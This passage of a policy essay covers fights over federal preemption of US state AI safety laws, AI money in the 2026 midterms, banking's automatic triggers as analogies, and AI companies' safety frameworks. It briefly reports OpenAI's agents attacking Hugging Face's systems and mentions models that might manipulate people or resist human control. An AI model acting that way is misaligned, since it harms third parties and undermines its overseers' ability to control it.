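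California's decision to act at all also counts against the price-of-restraint explanation. No state has more to lose from driving AI companies away, and its income tax receipts depend heavily on technology workers' share gains. But those interests may explain why Newsom rejected the strict bill and signed the mild one.

### Three attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law on the use of musicians' voices. She withdrew from the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the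 ban from the bill.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, the ban was going to fail, so its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Within months, House Republicans wanted to try again. Built In reports that Cruz, meanwhile, was warning that a patchwork of state rules could let China pull ahead, which applies the argument about rivalry with China to state regulation.

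President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and other agencies to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A federal bank regulator was able to exempt national banks from state mortgage laws in 2004 because it already had legal authority over those banks, but no agency has comparable authority over AI developers. Overriding state AI laws broadly therefore takes an act of Congress, which a minority of senators may be able to block.

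The order also did not deter many state lawmakers. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks, and Levy reported in June that legislators of both parties were regulating AI anyway (*Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, 2026).

The third attempt offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding some state laws. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have imposed safety duties on large frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)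 named a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would displace, arguing that the law burdened start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies.

The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave the frontier safety laws alone, but Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them. Roll Call found no difference in the draft between federalizing the laws and preempting them. Trahan's office helped write the draft, so its account is more reliable.

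The House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor into a ceiling. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. The White House, by contrast, had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

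### The bargain in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would be considerably stricter than any of the state laws in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- Any company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
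- Companies that also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a public safety framework and a yearly outside audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would have to keep a licensed private verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time.

A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or release. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on new evidence. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through this process. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's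 models had none of these protections. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Congress should legislate soon because the government currently relies on questionable powers that were not designed for frontier AI.

In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The sponsors named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Including SB 53 is slightly inconsistent with the word "new", since it was already in force.

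This is a much better trade for safety than the 2004 exemption for national banks, which replaced detailed state limits with a loose federal standard. It is also permanent, unlike the three-year override in the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that the July bill invites the public to report incidents but also drops the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee who reported an incident could then lose their job.

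Narrowing the preemption won over some opponents. The consumer group Public Knowledge had rejected the June draft because it would have barred states from passing even light transparency rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*, the group endorsed the July bill after the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover, leaving states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Obernolte argues that one standard is easier to follow than fifty, describing it as "clear rules of the road" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

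A series of incidents increased the pressure to act. In September, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, ten representatives from both parties urged House leaders to treat the attacks as "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

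Senators were working on a rival bill, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators, including Cruz, disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, was also circulating its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Hashim advocates stricter rules, but if he is right, even the large developer most associated with regulation prefers mild rules when Congress is close to writing them.

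On November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan announced a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to her release, carried by Targeted News Service. The most important question for the states is whether the text will let them keep stricter laws of their own, which would make the federal rules the minimum standard that Carson wanted. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, which should strengthen Trahan's position in the next session, although President Trump could still veto a bill.

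As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides the state safety laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the July bill since it was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. Like every unfinished bill, it lapses when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. New York's act is due to take effect on January 1.

### The money on both sides

AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Unlike the crypto industry's Fairshake, which had little competition, the AI committees opposed each other. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's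 president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, had significant backing from Anthropic.

Over a quarter of the money went into one race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the total for the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

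Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so primary voters did not choose looser rules. Bores also had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, which makes it hard to say that money decided the result. The spending might still discourage other state legislators from sponsoring strict bills, since they now know that a bill could attract $8 million of hostile advertising and can't count on $15 million to counter it.

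After New York, the committees became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Money spent on a candidate who will win anyway may earn goodwill but can't change who sits in Congress. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center buildout. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

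### What the November results can show

The largest spending effort in a competitive race also failed. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that opposition to data centers had helped shape several important races.

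Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Democrats did well across the country, and a Republican who lost a close race would probably have lost it without any AI money. According to Stan's account, most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races were defeated. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI rules, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Party seems to have mattered more than candidates' positions on AI, though there were too few races to rule out a modest effect from those positions.

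South Carolina is the best evidence of an effect separate from the national swing, because the state had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998 and Andrews made data centers part of her attack. But it is only one race, and the national swing also favored her. A better test would compare Democrats whom Leading the Future backed in close contests with other Democrats in similar contests, though few such cases exist because the network prefers safe seats.

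The data center votes are clearer, but they don't measure support for AI safety oversight. People who live near a proposed site worry about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks, which have little to do with whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Someone could reasonably oppose both a local data center and SB 53, or support both. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so 40 out of 41 is not a national average.

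Those votes could even ease the pressure on Washington. A politician who wants to look tough on AI can oppose a data center, which angry constituents will notice, and do nothing about frontier developers. But candidates who have learned that being associated with the AI industry hurts them with voters may be less willing to vote for a bill the industry wants, including one that overrides state laws. Both effects seem plausible, and votes in the next Congress should help show which is stronger.

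### A worried public

Public concern about AI has grown during the current investment boom, whereas confidence in banks peaked during the dot-com and housing booms. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred faster development.

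People remained worried after another year of the boom. In October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). The results of a single poll depend heavily on its wording, but Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

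These figures nearly rule out popular demand as the cause of the loosening in Washington. The federal government revoked its 2023 order and then spent a year and a half trying to stop states from regulating AI, while most voters wanted more caution. The industry seems to have understood this. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his past work for Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. That attack makes sense only if opposing AI rules would not have won those voters over.

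It's harder to show that public worry produced the state laws. Californians were already uneasy about AI when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and when he signed a milder bill a year later, the bill had changed more than public opinion had. Public worry may explain why a governor would want to sign some AI safety law, and the companies' influence may explain why the law was mild.

Polls also record what people say when asked, without their having to give anything up. They don't show how many people would vote against a legislator who removed an audit requirement or raised a revenue threshold, and probably few voters would hear about such a change. In the one contest where AI safety was a central issue, both leading candidates supported it, so voters didn't have to choose between a supporter of strict rules and an opponent.

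## Have automatic triggers in banking held up in booms?

State laws and worried voters can counter a boom's effect on oversight only if politicians keep responding to them while it lasts. An automatic trigger is a rule that requires a set action once a measured quantity crosses a set line, so the decision is made in advance. Banking has long had such rules. Two American triggers worked as written during the housing boom, but one rarely took effect before the crash and the other exempted most banks from paying for deposit insurance in good years. A Spanish trigger made banks build reserves during the boom, but not enough. An international buffer has worked only where officials chose to use it.

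### Closing banks before the money runs out

US regulators in the 1980s often gave weak banks more time. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), regulators could choose among many enforcement measures and preferred to work informally with banks. In about half of the 72 troubled cases GAO sampled, their efforts neither improved the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem.

Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which forces regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. The rule compares capital with a bank's total assets (the leverage ratio) and with its risk-weighted assets, in which a business loan counts for more than a government bond. A bank that fails either test drops to a lower capital category.

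| Category | Capital to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A recovery plan, usually within 45 days, and limits on dividends and growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger step, such as selling shares, merging or replacing managers |
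| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

In 2013, after the crisis, regulators raised the thresholds on a further test, which covered only the highest-quality capital, and added another test for common shares. Both changes are still in force, according to the eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*. Regulators also required the main banks of the largest US groups to score at least 6 percent on a broader leverage measure to count as well capitalized. In late 2025, with share prices near a record, they removed that test from the trigger and replaced it with a lower requirement. So regulators can change even automatic triggers as markets rise and fall.

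U.S. law makes it harder for regulators to be lenient with a weak bank than to be strict. Under *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, a regulator can treat a bank more strictly than its capital alone would require if it finds, after a hearing, that the bank is unsafe. To keep a critically undercapitalized bank open for more than 90 days, the regulator needs a written reason and the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. That permission expires after another 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized about nine months after entering that category, regulators must close it unless the regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable and it passes several other tests, such as a decline in bad loans.

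No US bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, so the rule had little to do in the boom and was mainly tested afterward. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. Every one of those failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling into those categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, going through the process seemed to cut losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Of the 299 banks that didn't fail, only 30 were still operating and clearly out of trouble at the end of the period.

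Forbearance doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, but that it had limited effect because it relied on capital and the downturn was sudden. Regulators also told GAO that the rule helped state officials close banks despite pressure to wait.

### Why reported capital falls late

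A bank's reported capital depends on how it values its loans. Suppose a bank reports $100 million of assets and $5 million of capital. Its leverage ratio is 5 percent, so it counts as well capitalized. If it is going to lose $6 million on its loans, it is already insolvent, but its reported ratio will stay at 5 percent until it records those losses. It may then drop from the highest capital category to the lowest at once. Nearly half of the banks that failed after becoming undercapitalized had been so for two quarters or less.

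The size of the losses also suggests that the reported figures were inaccurate. Closing a bank that really had capital equal to 2 percent of its assets should have cost the insurer little, but the typical loss was more than a quarter of the assets. Some of that loss came from selling loans in a bust, when buyers paid little, though much of it probably existed before the trigger fired.

A boom makes the delay worse. Few borrowers default while prices rise, and profits add to capital, so a bank's capital ratio can look healthiest when its lending is riskiest. Fewer than 10 banks a quarter were in the bottom three categories in 2006 and 2007, compared with an average of about 132 from 2008 to the autumn of 2010, so the rule mostly tightened oversight after the crash.

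Other measures worsened earlier. The gap in bad loans between banks that later failed and their healthier peers was already widening in 2006. In GAO's statistical model, a bank's chance of failing within a year rose from about 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent if it had an unusually high level of bad loans, and to 3.7 percent if its loans were unusually concentrated. Regulators had noticed many of these problems and had put more than 80 percent of the failed banks on a watch list, for more than a year on average. Yet they often took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days before failure.

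Early warnings are also less certain. In early 2008, GAO's model estimated an average risk of failure over the next year of about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, against 3 percent for healthy banks. A bank with a 20 percent risk will usually survive the year, so closing it automatically would be wrong, though limiting its growth might be reasonable. An early trigger therefore needs a milder response than a late one.

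The same weakness reappeared in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. Their main capital ratios at the end of 2022 were 12 and 10 percent, well above the required minimum. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that their assets grew by 198 and 134 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with 33 percent at a typical similar bank. Examiners had criticized both banks' plans for raising cash in an emergency, but the FDIC took no enforcement action against Signature until the day before it failed. The two failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

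In 2011 GAO urged regulators to consider triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators studied the idea and decided not to recommend it to Congress. FDIC officials told GAO that such triggers would cost little, but that the warning signs of one crisis might not fit the next and the public might see explicit limits as restrictions on lending. In 2010 Congress had told the Federal Reserve to write rules for early action based on a broad range of measures. The Fed proposed them in 2012 but never finished them. By February 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's newer request for noncapital triggers.

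The 1991 law included standards for management, loan quality and other matters besides capital. But in 1994 Congress gave regulators much more freedom over when to enforce those standards, and the FDIC used them to escalate a case only three times between January 2018 and GAO's 2024 report. The capital rule kept its mandatory steps, and regulators used it hundreds of times in the crisis.

### The insurance fund that stopped charging

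The FDIC pays for bank failures from a fund that banks finance through regular charges. The reserve ratio is the fund's balance divided by the deposits it insures. Under a 1996 law, the FDIC could not charge well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the ratio was at least 1.25 percent. According to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, at any given time over the next ten years, at least 90 percent of banks paid nothing.

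This trigger worked as Congress had written it, and officials could not override it. But it loosened the system in good times. Deposits kept growing while most banks paid nothing, so the ratio slipped from 1.33 percent at the end of 1996 to 1.21 percent at the end of 2006. In 2006 Congress restored the FDIC's power to charge every bank, and charges resumed in 2007. But the law also gave credits to banks that had paid into the fund in the 1990s. The ratio was almost unchanged at the end of 2007, at 1.22 percent.

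After banks began to fail, the FDIC raised its charges in early 2009 and imposed an extra $5.5 billion charge that June, in a quarter when the banking industry lost $3.7 billion. The fund still ended the year at −$20.9 billion. To raise cash without cutting banks' profits further, the FDIC made them pay about three years of charges in advance.

Using data from 1950 to 2010, the FDIC later found that moderate, steady charges would have kept the fund above zero through both banking crises of the period, but only if the ratio had been above 2 percent when each began. A rough calculation supports this for 2008. A 2 percent fund would have held about $89 billion that March, instead of $52.8 billion. The actual balance fell by about $74 billion over the next 21 months, even with the extra charges, so the larger fund would probably have stayed positive.

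The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act removed the limit on the fund's size and raised the minimum ratio to 1.35 percent. The FDIC set its own target for the ratio at 2 percent and planned to keep charges steady through good and bad years. In 2022 it raised charges, intending to keep the increase until the ratio reached the target. The target was still 2 percent for 2026, according to RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025).

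The ratio stood at 1.43 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and in June the FDIC proposed cutting its charges, citing the health of the fund (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). The fund was above the legal minimum and still growing, so a cut would not have the same effect as the old ban on charges. But officials proposed it after several quiet years for banks, and before the fund had reached the level they had judged necessary for a crisis.

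### Spain's reserve formula

Spain's central bank tried to make banks save for bad years during good ones. Banks normally set money aside, as provisions, when particular borrowers get into trouble, so provisions are small in a boom and large in a bust, when banks can least afford them. From 2000, Spanish banks also had to set money aside for the average losses on their kind of lending. When their actual provisions were below that average, they paid the difference into a reserve, and when they were above it, they drew on the reserve.

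In 2005 the central bank combined this charge with an older one on new lending. A bank's yearly payment into the reserve became

α × (increase in loans) + β × (total loans) − provisions for specific bad loans.

For each type of loan, the central bank set α, the losses expected on new lending in a normal year, and β, the average yearly provision over a full cycle. For medium-risk loans, α was 1.8 percent and β was 0.65 percent.

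Suppose a bank's medium-risk loans grow from €100 billion to €120 billion in a boom year, and it needs only €0.1 billion to cover specific bad loans. It must add €1.04 billion to its reserve, which is €0.36 billion for the growth plus €0.78 billion for the average loss, minus the €0.1 billion. If lending then stops growing and the amount needed for specific bad loans jumps to €3 billion, the formula gives €0.78 billion minus €3 billion, so the bank can take €2.22 billion out of the reserve.

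The formula responded to lending, so it took effect well before borrowers defaulted. It applied every year to every bank it covered, and no official had to decide that a boom was under way. Müller found that regulators in other countries tended to put off tightening before elections, but such delays could not affect payments under a standing formula.

Officials could still change the formula. The 2005 version raised the yearly payments but lowered the ceiling on the reserve. *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers, and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) describes the net effect as a modest loosening for most banks. Much of the change came from new international accounting standards, which generally let banks count only losses that had already happened. Even so, a regulator reduced the reserve requirement in the middle of one of Europe's largest housing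 booms. Under the new ceiling, the bank in the example could hold at most €2.7 billion in reserve. It would reach that limit in less than three years and could lose most of the reserve in one bad year.

The researchers then compared lending to the same firms by banks with larger and smaller reserves. When the crisis came, each extra percentage point of capital buffer raised a bank's credit to firms by 9 percentage points, the firms' employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. These effects are large, and because the researchers compared loans to the same firms, healthier customers at banks with bigger buffers are unlikely to explain them.

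The reserves helped firms through the crisis but did much less to restrain the boom. The study found that banks outside the rule, or less affected by it, took up some of the lending. Spanish credit to firms and households still grew by more than 20 percent a year in 2005 and 2006. Supervision outside the formula was also weaker. In May 2006 the central bank's inspectors wrote to the economy minister to complain that their governor was too passive about the risks. By the end of 2007 the reserve was a little over 1 percent of loans, which was far too small to prevent a crisis. Six years later more than 13 percent of loans were in default, and the government had borrowed about €41 billion from its eurozone partners to rescue banks.

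### The buffer that officials may leave at zero

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, created a countercyclical capital buffer. Regulators are meant to raise it when credit grows too fast, so that banks hold more capital in a boom, and release it in a bust, so that banks can keep lending. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses but doesn't have to close.

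The committee's guide starts from the credit gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to national income and the long-run trend of that ratio. For gaps between 2 and 10 percentage points, the guide gives

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent, which is $12.5 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. The guide gives zero below 2 points and 2.5 percent above 10 points. National regulators look at the result but make their own decision, which they have to explain. This approach is called guided discretion.

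Norway announced a buffer in 2013. Sweden, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Iceland, Denmark and others followed, and by the end of 2019 Norway and Sweden had both reached 2.5 percent. When the pandemic hit in the spring of 2020, most of these countries cut their buffers within weeks. The rules also limit the competition between governments that weakens other kinds of oversight. When a country raises its buffer, other members of the system must apply the same rate, up to 2.5 percent, to their own banks' loans in that country. Spain's reserve rule had no similar protection against lenders it didn't cover.

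The United States has never raised its buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2016) set out how the Fed would decide whether to do so. In the debate that followed in 2018, some experts thought that the Fed's yearly stress tests, which measure whether large banks could survive a severe recession, already served the same purpose, according to Rocha's *At the Fed, increasing talk of activating countercyclical capital buffer*. In March 2019 the Fed's board voted 4 to 1 to leave the buffer at zero because it thought that risks were not far enough above normal and that large banks already had high capital requirements at all times.

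A binding formula would also have set the buffer at zero. The trend in US credit still reflected the borrowing of the 2000s, so credit in the 2010s was below trend and the gap was negative. A large boom thus makes the measure slower to detect the next one. The formula would have worked better in the previous boom, when the US gap passed 10 points, enough to require the full buffer. British regulators raised their buffer in 2017 although their own credit gap was deeply negative, so judgment can also be stricter than a formula.

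The economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang studied which countries use the buffer. *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* (Edge and Liang, 2017) found that 41 of 58 countries had a committee of several agencies to watch for risks to the financial system. Only two of the committees could order action against a boom, and 11 could tell an agency to act or explain why not. *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) found that countries were more likely to use the buffer if their committees had stronger powers and fewer member agencies, which makes agreement easier.

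The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), reports that countries were even more likely to raise the buffer if the committee or the finance ministry could set it directly. The pattern didn't hold for central banks, according to slides by Edge and Liang (2019). This is surprising because finance ministries are closer to elected politicians than central banks are. A clear duty to decide may matter more than distance from politics. But governments that already worry about booms may be more likely to create strong committees, so the committees may not be the cause.

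### What makes a trigger hold

| Trigger | Measure | Who can soften it | Effect during a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | Reported capital | The regulator and the FDIC together, in writing | Rarely fired |
| Deposit insurance charges, 1996–2006 | Insurance fund relative to deposits | Only Congress | Most banks paid nothing |
| Spain's reserves | Loans and average past losses | The central bank, by changing the formula | Reserves grew, but stayed small |
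| Basel buffer | Credit relative to its trend | The national regulator | Depended on the country |

None of the four triggers combined an early measure, an action that followed without a new decision, and a rule that was hard to change. Spain's came closest, and it was the only one to impose a binding cost on banks throughout the housing boom. But its rule was too easy to change, since the central bank could lower the ceiling itself. Prompt corrective action, by contrast, has steps that are mandatory by law, but its measure moves too late.

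Congress had made the ban on insurance charges hard to change, which only prolonged the mistake. Rules should therefore be hard, but not impossible, to change. Prompt corrective action is a reasonable compromise because a regulator can be stricter on its own but needs a second agency's agreement and a written reason to be more lenient. It also addresses the best argument for discretion, which is that officials sometimes see risks a formula misses, as British officials did in 2017.

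Even a trigger that fires on time every year can require too little money. The Spanish and American funds both shrank far faster in the crisis than they had grown in the boom.

### An early measure for AI

Like reported capital, the serious-incident reports that California and New York require are useful but arrive after something has gone wrong. Tests of what a model can do come earlier, and companies mostly base their own safety thresholds on them. But these tests require a finished or nearly finished model, and by then the developer has spent the money to build it and wants to release it.

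The closest equivalent to Spain's loan growth is probably the computing power a developer plans to use for training a model. The developer must book it months ahead, and its cloud or chip suppliers know roughly how much it has. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on computing power, but its fixed threshold would become outdated. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually stay below the threshold. As budgets rise, many ordinary models exceed it, which gives companies a fair reason to ask for a higher one.

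A relative measure would adjust as models grow. For example, a law could require outside testing whenever a developer plans to use more than four times the computing power of its largest model that outsiders have already tested. A company that grew in smaller steps would still reach the threshold, because each new model would be compared with the largest tested one. After two threefold increases, it would be at nine times the tested level. The number four is arbitrary, and the measure would miss gains made after training, such as those from more time to work on a problem or access to new tools.

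Nobody yet knows what amount of computing power should be the trigger. GAO could check its bank indicators against 295 failures, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters. This is a strong argument against an automatic ban at any given amount, but a much weaker one against automatic testing, because a false alarm would take up some of a developer's staff time and perhaps a few weeks. Any stricter measures could then depend on the test results.

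Such a rule would also need protection from later changes. Requiring two agencies to approve any exemption, publish their reasons and renew it every 90 days would make it harder to grant exemptions quietly during a boom. Lawmakers could still delay the whole rule, as EU lawmakers did.

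## Have AI companies' own safety triggers held up?

AI companies set their own safety triggers before lawmakers set any. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. When new models came near these triggers, the companies mostly added the safeguards they had promised. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready, blaming competition. It still chose to delay its next model nine months later.

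### What the companies promised

In an if-then commitment, a company specifies how it will respond if a model has a particular dangerous ability. For example, if tests suggest that a model could give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. These might be filters that block dangerous answers, or better protection for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy.

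Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out rising levels of safeguards, attached the strictest consequence to its safety triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

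Such a promise is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes or delays relaxing a rule later. The penalty here was damage to Anthropic's reputation, including among employees who had joined partly because of its safety policies. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, and its board could change the text.

The three companies' frameworks differ less in their thresholds than in who controls them. The table uses Anthropic's 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

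| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges that a model has crossed a line | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review councils |
| Who can amend the text | The board, after consulting a trust | Company leaders, advised by the same group | Google |
| What happens if a rival moves first | No general duty to pause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | Google's adoption of the safeguards may depend on what others do |

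At each company, the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous also want to sell it. OpenAI's board can reverse decisions by the company's leaders, but that check works only if the board chooses to use it.

In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it loosen its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, whereas a bank regulator that wants to be lenient needs a second agency's consent.

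Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, lists an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" in its contents. *TIME* reported that the company promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought Anthropic was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay would therefore not apply if they thought a competitor was ahead, however dangerous they thought Anthropic's models were.

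### Thresholds that took effect

The best example of a company following its own rule came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but they had not ruled it out either. The company's policy required the next level of safeguards in that case, so Anthropic added filters and tightened its security without waiting for proof.

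Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had changed what that level of security required. According to its version history, the older text did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new text also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and every insider whom a government had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been realistic, because a company can hardly defend its secrets against its own best engineers, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before the company first had to meet it.

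Other companies applied their thresholds similarly. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The next month Google DeepMind added protections to a version of Gemini 2.5 that had reached an early-warning level for weapons-related knowledge. In September the company widened its framework to cover manipulation and models that might resist human control.

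These responses let companies sell the products. The filters use computing power and sometimes block a legitimate biologist's question, but they rarely cause a company to fall behind its competitors.

A company can also dispute what its own rule requires after a model triggers it. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required to prevent a model from acting against its operators. As Fortune reported that month, OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods, and blamed ambiguous wording.

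In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to give the safety margin its safety policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

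### The end of the pause commitment

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which removed the commitment to pause. It had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month.

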